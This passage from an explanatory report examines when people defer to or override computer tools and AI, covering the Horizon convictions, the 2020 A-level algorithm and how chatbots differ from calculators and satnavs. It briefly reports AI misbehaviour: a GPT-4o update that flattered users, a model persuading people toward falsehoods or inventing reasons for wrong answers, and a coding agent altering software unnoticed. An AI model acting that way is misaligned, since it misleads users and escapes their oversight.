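If this explanation is right, how often people override AI should depend on who gets punished when they do. Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) described medical cases to about 2,000 American adults and asked them to judge the doctor as jurors might. When an AI system recommended the standard treatment, people judged a doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way. Blame can also make people more careful. In Skitka and colleagues' later experiment, students made fewer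 errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. People should therefore make better decisions about when to override AI if they have to answer for the result than if they are blamed for departing from its advice.

### The Horizon convictions

An English rule of evidence shows how an institution can make deference to a computer the default. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors could not use a computer's records unless they showed that the computer had been working properly. A former police officer quoted in Computer Weekly's *Change to rules on computer evidence will be an 'outcome'* recalled having to write "system statements" to show this. Mason's *Evidence from computers* reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded in 1997 that the section served "no useful purpose". Parliament repealed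 it in 1999, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) commented that trust came with familiarity.

There is a good case for a rule like this. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, points out that presumptions keep cases manageable and that a court can set one aside when the evidence is against it. Few people would want a trial to stop while an expert proved that a phone had displayed a text message correctly. The Law Commission also relied on the view that most computer errors were either obvious at once or caused by someone entering the wrong data.

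That view was wrong about Horizon, the accounting software that the Post Office introduced in 1999. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls at branches where no money was missing. Computer Weekly reported that the Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, had supported the change in the law. The Post Office then relied on the presumption in court, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze). Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who run local branches, between 1999 and 2015. In 2019 a group of 555 subpostmasters proved in the High Court that Horizon could create false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing about 900 convictions.

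Many subpostmasters had noticed that the figures were wrong but could not prove it. Under the checking rule, their loss (L) was enormous, but their chance of finding the fault (d) was close to zero because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the system's records. The Post Office could have found the fault much more easily but would not go to prison if the software was wrong. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on algorithms in criminal justice, told the government that defendants would face the same difficulty with "black box" systems that even experts struggle to explain.

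A presumption that is nearly always right can still be unreliable in the cases that reach court. Suppose that out of 100,000 monthly branch accounts, software wrongly reports a shortfall in 100, and staff steal money in another 100. The software is right about 99.9% of the accounts, but half of the shortfalls it reports are false.

It is harder to say how many convictions the presumption caused. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that no rule change could stop a party from misleading the court. Section 69, the old rule, may not have been much protection either. While it was still in force, the Post Office also prosecuted users of Capture, a program that preceded Horizon. An official review body has sent two of those convictions to the Court of Appeal. Flinders's *Post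 Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* reports that the Post Office is contesting the appeals, arguing that there seems to be other evidence against the defendants.

Reform has been slow. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption. Her amendment would have required courts to satisfy themselves that computer evidence was reliable, unless nobody challenged it or could reasonably do so. She withdrew it after the minister offered to address the problem through court rules (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Arbuthnot noted that France, Germany and India all had stricter requirements and that their criminal courts still functioned. Baroness Kidron called the new plan a "quick fix" and asked for a fuller review of the presumption, partly because AI can produce plausible falsehoods (Parallel Parliament).

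The rules under discussion would change less than Chakrabarti wanted. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* describes them as encouraging compliance with conditions that already exist. According to the committee's *1 May 2026 minutes*, members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked, and approved a draft for ministers to discuss with interested peers. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft belonged, so the presumption remains.

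American rule-makers are also hesitating over their proposed federal rule, which would apply the reliability standard for expert witnesses to some machine-generated evidence. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action on it pending more study.

### When nobody decides to trust the tool

People often keep whatever setting they are given. In an online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003), 42% of people agreed to become organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82% when they had to opt out. For the same reason, people are more likely to use a tool that is already switched on.

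The choices built into a tool also become harder to see. Rona-Tas compares credit scoring to the bicycle. Bicycle designers once argued over how to steer it, but riders now take handlebars for granted. In the same way, few borrowers or lenders think about who decided what counts as a bad loan.

Spelling checkers are again the best example, because writers at first had to start them and later had to switch them off. Courts have come to depend on computers in a similar way. In 2024, ministers resisted changing the presumption because almost all criminal cases involve computer evidence. Kidron replied that evidence so widespread should not be "above the law", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*.

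School calculators are the clearest counterexample, because schools and exam boards allowed them only after a long public argument. Building a tool into a device doesn't guarantee that people will accept it either, as the reaction to Apple's first maps app showed.

If defaults matter most, overrides should drop when a company switches an AI feature on, even if the AI is no more accurate and users trust it no more. Labelling a passage as AI-written would then increase checking, because some people had not known. If people already know and skip checking to save effort, the label should make little difference unless it also shows them where to look.

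### Tools that people rejected

All of this evidence has a selection problem. This report covers the five everyday tools because they won acceptance, so anything they have in common could look like the cause of it. Suppose that people doubted 100 tools at first and eventually accepted 20, all of which had become more reliable. If 60 of the 80 rejected tools had also become more reliable, three out of four tools that improved would still have been rejected. Someone who looked only at the 20 accepted tools would miss this and see strong support for the first explanation.

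The best-known rejection of an algorithm in Britain came in summer 2020, after the pandemic had stopped pupils from sitting their A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Teachers in England gave each pupil a grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. For all but small groups, the exam regulator, Ofqual, then used an algorithm that left out the teachers' grades. It calculated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from the school's recent results and its pupils' earlier exam scores, and assigned them in rank order. About 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. Four days after the results came out, following protests, the government let pupils keep whichever grade was higher.

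No pupil could prove what she would have scored in an exam, just as a refused borrower can't prove that he would have repaid. The algorithm was dropped anyway, so people can turn against a tool without seeing a definite error. But pupils had two advantages that refused borrowers usually lack. They had a competing estimate from people who knew them, and hundreds of thousands of them got their results on the same morning.

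Blame explains the reversal better, since ministers soon had more to fear from keeping the algorithm than from dropping it. But blame could also have explained the opposite outcome. If the grades had stood, we could say the formula had protected ministers from the charge of letting grades inflate. To test this explanation properly, researchers would have to predict who would be blamed.

The reversal also doesn't show that the teachers were more accurate. The share of grades at A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. Ofqual had tested its algorithm on the 2019 results, but it had no teachers' rankings for that year, so it used the order in which pupils had actually finished. This probably made the algorithm look more accurate than it was.

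Google Flu Trends supports the first explanation more clearly. Starting in 2008, it used people's searches to estimate the spread of flu in America, and official counts of doctor visits came out soon afterwards. David Lazer and colleagues (2014) found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

MYCIN, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, is evidence against that explanation. In a test on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists rated 65% of its recommendations acceptable. Five members of Stanford's medical faculty scored between 42.5% and 62.5%. Despite these results, MYCIN never went into routine use. Doctors had to answer a long series of typed questions on a separate computer, and nobody knew who would be liable for a mistake.

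Microsoft's animated paper clip appeared by default in Office 97 and offered help that many people had not asked for. After users complained, Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001 and later removed it. Unlike a spell-checker's wavy red line, the paper clip interrupted people, so a default may produce deference only when the tool is easy to ignore.

Some tools failed before users could judge them. A former salesperson quoted by Rona-Tas said an attempt to sell universities a scoring system for choosing students collapsed because "they could not come up with a performance definition". Lenders, by contrast, could at least agree to count missed payments.

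These cases can't show how often each cause leads to rejection, because they are a selected group too. People remember the A-level algorithm because it ended in protests. Most unsuccessful tools probably lost their users without anyone recording why.

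## Theory: how AI systems differ from the everyday tools

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, teachers and AI companies have often compared chatbots to calculators. The comparison suggests that worries about AI will fade as most worries about calculators did. But the calculator is the most dependable of the five everyday tools, so almost anything seems unreliable by comparison. People came to follow satnavs, weather forecasts and credit scores even though these share several of the faults that critics find in chatbots.

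### "A calculator for words"

By January 2023, public schools in New York City, Los Angeles and Seattle had banned ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that schools had adapted to calculators by changing what they tested, and that this was "a more extreme version of that" (Gizmodo). In June he told students in Tokyo that ChatGPT was "sort of like a calculator for words" (The Japan Times, 2023). He used the phrase again at Harvard a year later and called the early reaction to calculators overblown (Harvard Gazette, *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?*, 2024).

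Altman had a commercial interest, but some educators agreed with him. Romero (2023) quotes Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford professor who predicted that ChatGPT would be "the calculator for writing", and a high school teacher who wanted chatbots to become that but did not yet know how. The International Baccalaureate (IB), which sets school exams in many countries, refused to ban AI. Its director of assessment expected AI to become part of everyday life, like calculators and spell-checkers (Glanville, 2023). Yet the IB does not count text that AI wrote as a student's own work and requires students to credit it, whereas nobody has to credit a calculator.

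The programmer Simon Willison (2023) defended a narrower version of the comparison in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*. He argued that people go wrong when they treat a chatbot as a search engine, and recommended using it to work on language, such as summarising a text. Users can check a summary against the text they supplied, but they may have nothing to check a factual answer against. Many chatbots can now search the web, which blurs this distinction.

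Most of these people were predicting that schools would adapt, or that pupils would go on learning. Neither prediction requires a chatbot to be as accurate as a calculator. *The calculator analogy*, by Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, gives some support to the prediction about learning. It cites four meta-analyses in which students who used language models generally learned more, though most of the studies were short and did not retest the students later. But in the Turkish trial, pupils did worse in an exam after practising with an ordinary chatbot. Schools have not settled the matter either. In September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles "hit the brakes" on students' use of AI, according to Education Week's *Teachers Debate AI in Classrooms* (2026).

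Critics say that comparing AI to calculators is misleading. Lodge, Yang and colleagues call calculators an unsuitable model for how students will use AI in *It's not like a calculator*. *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'* (Rodriguez Louro, 2025) lists five differences, including the harm to low-paid workers who sifted traumatic material for ChatGPT and the water that data centres use. These harms may be good reasons to object to AI, but they don't affect whether a user can spot a wrong answer. Rodriguez Louro also says that chatbots, unlike calculators, have social and linguistic biases. But spell-checkers can disadvantage language learners, and credit scores can disadvantage one group more than another, so bias does not separate AI from all five tools.

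### Same question, different answer

Rodriguez Louro points out that a calculator always gives 111 for 888 ÷ 8. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks one of the more likely words at random, so the same question can get different answers.

In *LLMs are not calculators*, for example, Jackson (2025), a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked GPT-5.1 whether adding a number to a phone book and then removing it always leaves the book as it was. It does not. If the number was already there, adding it changes nothing and removing it deletes the original entry. The model missed this problem on one run. On another it found the problem, but only after listing conditions that it wrongly claimed would prevent it.

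A spell-checker with a fixed word list is as repeatable as a calculator, and so is a credit score as long as the borrower's file doesn't change. A satnav with live traffic reports may give different routes for the same trip at eight o'clock and at eleven, because traffic is part of its input even though the driver doesn't enter it. Chatbots have hidden input too. Jackson explains that the software adds earlier messages from the conversation, and sometimes material from previous conversations, to each new question. Two people who type the same words may therefore be giving the model different input.

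Developers can make some models pick the most likely word every time, though Jones and colleagues note that GPT-5 does not offer the usual setting for this. This makes answers more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. The rigged calculator gave the grandmother's age as 60 however often students retyped the sum, and a satnav with an old map can send every driver to the same missing bridge. Varied answers can also be correct, since a chatbot could word its answer to 888 ÷ 8 in ten different ways and be right each time.

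Deterministic tools, which always give the same output for the same input, can therefore still leave the outcome uncertain, so determinism alone does not separate them from AI. Two applicants with identical files get the same credit score, but one may repay and the other default. Weather models can also be repeatable, but their forecasts are uncertain because small gaps in the measurements grow into large errors. Forecasters therefore run a model many times from slightly different starting points. If it rains in 70% of the runs, that is evidence for a 70% chance of rain, and a dry day would not prove the forecast wrong.

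Varying answers can even help a user catch a mistake. Jackson's two runs gave conflicting answers, so anyone who saw both would know that at least one was wrong. But asking again won't expose an error that recurs. Jackson says language models sometimes invent the names of library functions, which are ready-made pieces of code. The same invented names come up so often that hackers can publish harmful code under them and wait for careless programmers to use it.

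### Is there a right answer?

Every sum has a right answer, but choosing which sum to do takes judgement. Voinea and colleagues give the example of friends splitting a bill, where a calculator can divide the total but the friends have to decide which items to include.

Most words have an accepted spelling, but the right grammar can depend on what the writer meant, as it did in "Multiple regression was run". It either rains or stays dry. One route is quickest, even if the driver never finds out which. Lenders, however, choose their own definition of a bad loan.

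People ask chatbots for train times, which are right or wrong, and for advice on whether to leave a job, which may have no single right answer. Someone who rejects career advice hasn't necessarily corrected a mistake. An experiment like LaCour's would also be hard to run on such advice, because researchers could not agree on what counts as an error. But the advice may include facts that the user can check, such as the length of a notice period or the terms of a pension.

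Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Suppose a logical formula contains 30 statements, each either true or false. Finding a combination that makes the formula true could mean trying more than a billion, but checking a proposed combination takes one quick calculation. Jackson suggests that some uses of AI have the same advantage. A programmer can test code that would have taken days to write, and a lawyer can look up a citation.

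He also warns that many people won't bother to check, especially near a deadline, and that an answer may mislead because of what it leaves out. Students on his software course insisted that a framework lacked certain features, although a web search would have found them in the public documentation. To catch such an omission, a user has to suspect that something is missing. Spell-checkers have the same weakness, since nothing prompts the writer to look at an unmarked error.

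### A good record in one task

Each of the five everyday tools does a narrow range of jobs. Anthony Bucci, in a comment that Willison quotes on his blog, contrasts the calculator's well-defined uses with the open-ended uses of chatbots. His point applies to the other four tools as well. A driver who has followed a satnav for a year has learned something about how reliable its directions are, and she uses it only for directions.

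Even a narrow tool can be more reliable at one job than another. The program on El Faro was up to date for ordinary wind and waves but hours behind on the hurricane. Uneven reliability is a much larger problem with AI. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants. On tasks that suited the model, it made them faster and improved their work. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Newer models might well manage that task, but users would still have to find out what those models can't do.

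People may carry trust from one subject to another too readily. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, which mixed questions on several subjects, 90% of participants followed GPT-5 on the last question if it had been right four times out of four, and 55% did if it had been right two times out of four. The experiment did not test whether trust earned on a physics question carried over to a logic one. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the subject of an AI's answers to see whether people checked some subjects more closely.

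AI can also take over more of a single task. Voinea and colleagues divide a task into framing the problem, working it out and interpreting the result. A chatbot can do all three, whereas a calculator does only the second, which leaves its user two chances to notice an error. The other everyday tools fall in between. A driver using satnav still chooses the destination and watches the road, but a lender that buys a credit score also accepts someone else's definition of a bad borrower.

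A tool may replace the skill its user needs to check it. Jackson argues that calculators never replaced estimation, which is how people catch absurd totals. Someone who has a chatbot do their reading, reasoning and writing for years may get little practice at judging arguments, though this is a conjecture. Jackson accepts that AI could also help people, such as those with dyslexia, express good ideas.

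### Fluent mistakes

Blanchard and colleagues point out that a chatbot's wrong answer can be as fluent, confident and well organised as a right one. Wrong calculator results and wrong credit scores also look like right ones. Satnav and forecast errors are often easier to spot, but only because drivers can see the road and everyone can see the weather.

Readers normally judge a writer by their prose, as they did with misspelled student essays, whereas a number gives them less to judge by. A chatbot that rarely makes spelling mistakes may therefore seem competent on subjects where it is not. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this to seeing a face in a cloud. People are used to fluent language coming from a mind that understands it, so they may assume understanding on too little evidence. Freire and colleagues add that a model's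 accuracy can decline in a long conversation. The user gets no warning of this if the writing stays equally polished.

An Air Canada customer relied on misleading fare information from the airline's chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The customer could have checked the answer fairly easily but had no obvious reason to doubt it.

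Unlike the everyday tools, an AI system can argue for its mistakes, and those arguments can persuade people. A satnav may show that a route saves six minutes, and American lenders have to give rejected applicants reasons, but neither a satnav nor a credit score can reply to objections. In the last conversation of Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, human advisors persuaded 65% of participants when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. The drop was smaller for GPT-5, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers did not tell participants whether the advisor was a person or a model, so GPT-5 probably persuaded them more through what it wrote than through any special respect they had for AI.

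### New versions and actions

A pocket calculator works the same way for as long as it lasts, but the other four tools can change while keeping their names. Map companies remove roads from their maps, software firms update their checkers, and lenders adjust their scorecards. Weather services replace their models, usually after running the new version alongside the old one and comparing the results.

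An AI company can change a chatbot's accuracy, tone and willingness to disagree in a single update. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users too much. Developers can often request a particular dated version, as Jones and colleagues did with GPT-5, but only until the company retires it. The researchers had to switch to GPT-5 because OpenAI was retiring GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 never conceded an argument, though GPT-4.5 sometimes had.

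An update may correct errors, but it also makes what users have learned about the model less useful. Someone who had checked 200 of the 352 drafts needed in Lijo's example might have to start again if the company replaced the model.

Some AI systems also act on their own answers. Agents, for example, use a language model to carry out a series of steps, such as editing files or sending messages. On Jackson's course in autumn 2025, almost 80% of students seem to have ignored a warning and used an automated coding tool that altered the course's underlying software, apparently without their noticing. Calculators, forecasts and satnavs leave any action to the user, but autocorrect changes words by itself, and some lenders use credit scores to decide applications without human review.

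The checking rule depends on a person seeing the output before it does harm. With an agent, the person may see the result only afterwards. She can restore an altered file from a copy, but she can't unsend a confidential e-mail. Designers can make the agent ask permission before each important step. But if nearly all the requests are harmless, people may start approving them without reading them, much as the operators in Parasuraman's experiment stopped noticing failures in a usually reliable system.

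### Doubts, questions and second opinions

AI also has features that could make its mistakes easier to catch. A chatbot's answer can mark one date as certain and another as uncertain, which most calculators, satnavs and spelling checkers don't do. Weather forecasts do include probabilities, and forecasters have had decades of daily results to test them against. Lenders can also turn a credit score into an estimated chance of default.

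A model's stated doubts are useful only if they match its errors. Suppose ten of its 100 answers are wrong and it marks 20 as doubtful. If eight of the errors are among those 20, a user who checks only the marked answers can find up to eight. If the model marked 20 answers at random, she could expect to find no more than about two. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which researchers made a model's explanations reflect its internal confidence, and users' confidence then came closer to the model's accuracy. But they think an organisation's chatbot is unlikely to indicate unprompted that it has no data behind an answer.

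Users can also question a chatbot. Jackson asks it for concrete examples when he reads a research paper, and has it rebut his criticisms. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, discussion seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Without feedback, participants who saw only a one-line answer accepted 25% of the true answers that contradicted their own and 32% of the false ones. After a conversation, the figures were 81% and 48%.

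The conversations therefore made people more likely to accept false answers, but they increased acceptance of true ones far more. If these rates held elsewhere, conversation would leave people with more right answers than one-line advice as long as the assistant was right in over 22% of its disagreements with them. The 22% figure is only a rough guide, because in those early conversations each participant's assistant was either always right or always wrong.

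A model can also give a made-up reason for a wrong answer, or drop a correct answer when a user disputes it. Asking it for a source or a test is safer than asking whether it is sure, because the user can then check the answer against something other than the model.

Another AI system can check the answer too. Drivers can compare two satnav apps, and weather forecasters routinely compare models, but a second language model can check an essay, a contract or a computer program in seconds and for very little money. The check works best if the second model makes different mistakes from the first. Averaging several weather models often gives a better forecast than using a single model, partly because the models' errors tend to cancel out.

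Language models share many of their errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Every newer model that Marcoccia and colleagues tried got the same film question wrong. Similar training data is a likely cause, but conventional software can share errors too. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students had written independently, and found that different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance.

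These invented figures show how shared errors weaken a second opinion. Both models are wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, and each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. In the first column, their mistakes are unrelated. In the second, they are both wrong on 50 questions and give the same wrong answer to 30 of those.

| Per 1,000 questions | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
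| Both models right | 810 | 850 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 3 | 30 |
| The models disagree | 187 | 120 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.4% | 3.4% |

A user who accepted every answer the two models agreed on would accept about ten times as many errors in the second case as in the first. The second model would still be worth consulting, since each model is wrong 10% of the time on its own. Its check is also more independent if it does not see the first model's answer. Jackson similarly suggests that people who ask a chatbot to criticise their writing turn off the feature that brings in earlier conversations, so that the chatbot judges only the text they submit.

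The next table shows how each difference affects justified overriding, which means rejecting an answer that is wrong. A difference that only makes people reject more answers, whether right or wrong, does not count as making justified overriding easier.

| Difference | Tools it separates from AI | Justified overriding |
|---|---|---|
| The same question can get different answers | Calculator, spelling checker and credit score; satnav and forecasts less clearly | Easier if the user asks twice and the error does not recur |
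| There may be no single right answer | Mainly the calculator; spelling checker and forecasts to a lesser extent | Harder for essays and advice; little change for facts |
| One system does many kinds of task | All five | Harder, because a good record in one task may mislead in another |
| Fluent wording makes errors look competent | All five, most clearly satnav and forecasts, whose errors often show on the road or in the sky | Harder |
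| The system can argue for a wrong answer | All five | Harder |
| The system changes under the same name | Mainly the calculator | Harder, because users' experience goes out of date |
| The system can act before anyone checks | Calculator, satnav and forecasts; not autocorrect or automated lending | Harder, and too late if nobody can undo the action |
| The system can express doubt about a particular claim | Calculator, spelling checker and most satnavs; not forecasts | Easier if its doubts match its errors |
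| The system can answer questions | All five | Easier if the user gets something to check; harder if she gets only a persuasive excuse |
| Another system can check many kinds of answer cheaply | All five, but only in degree | Easier, but less so when the systems share errors |
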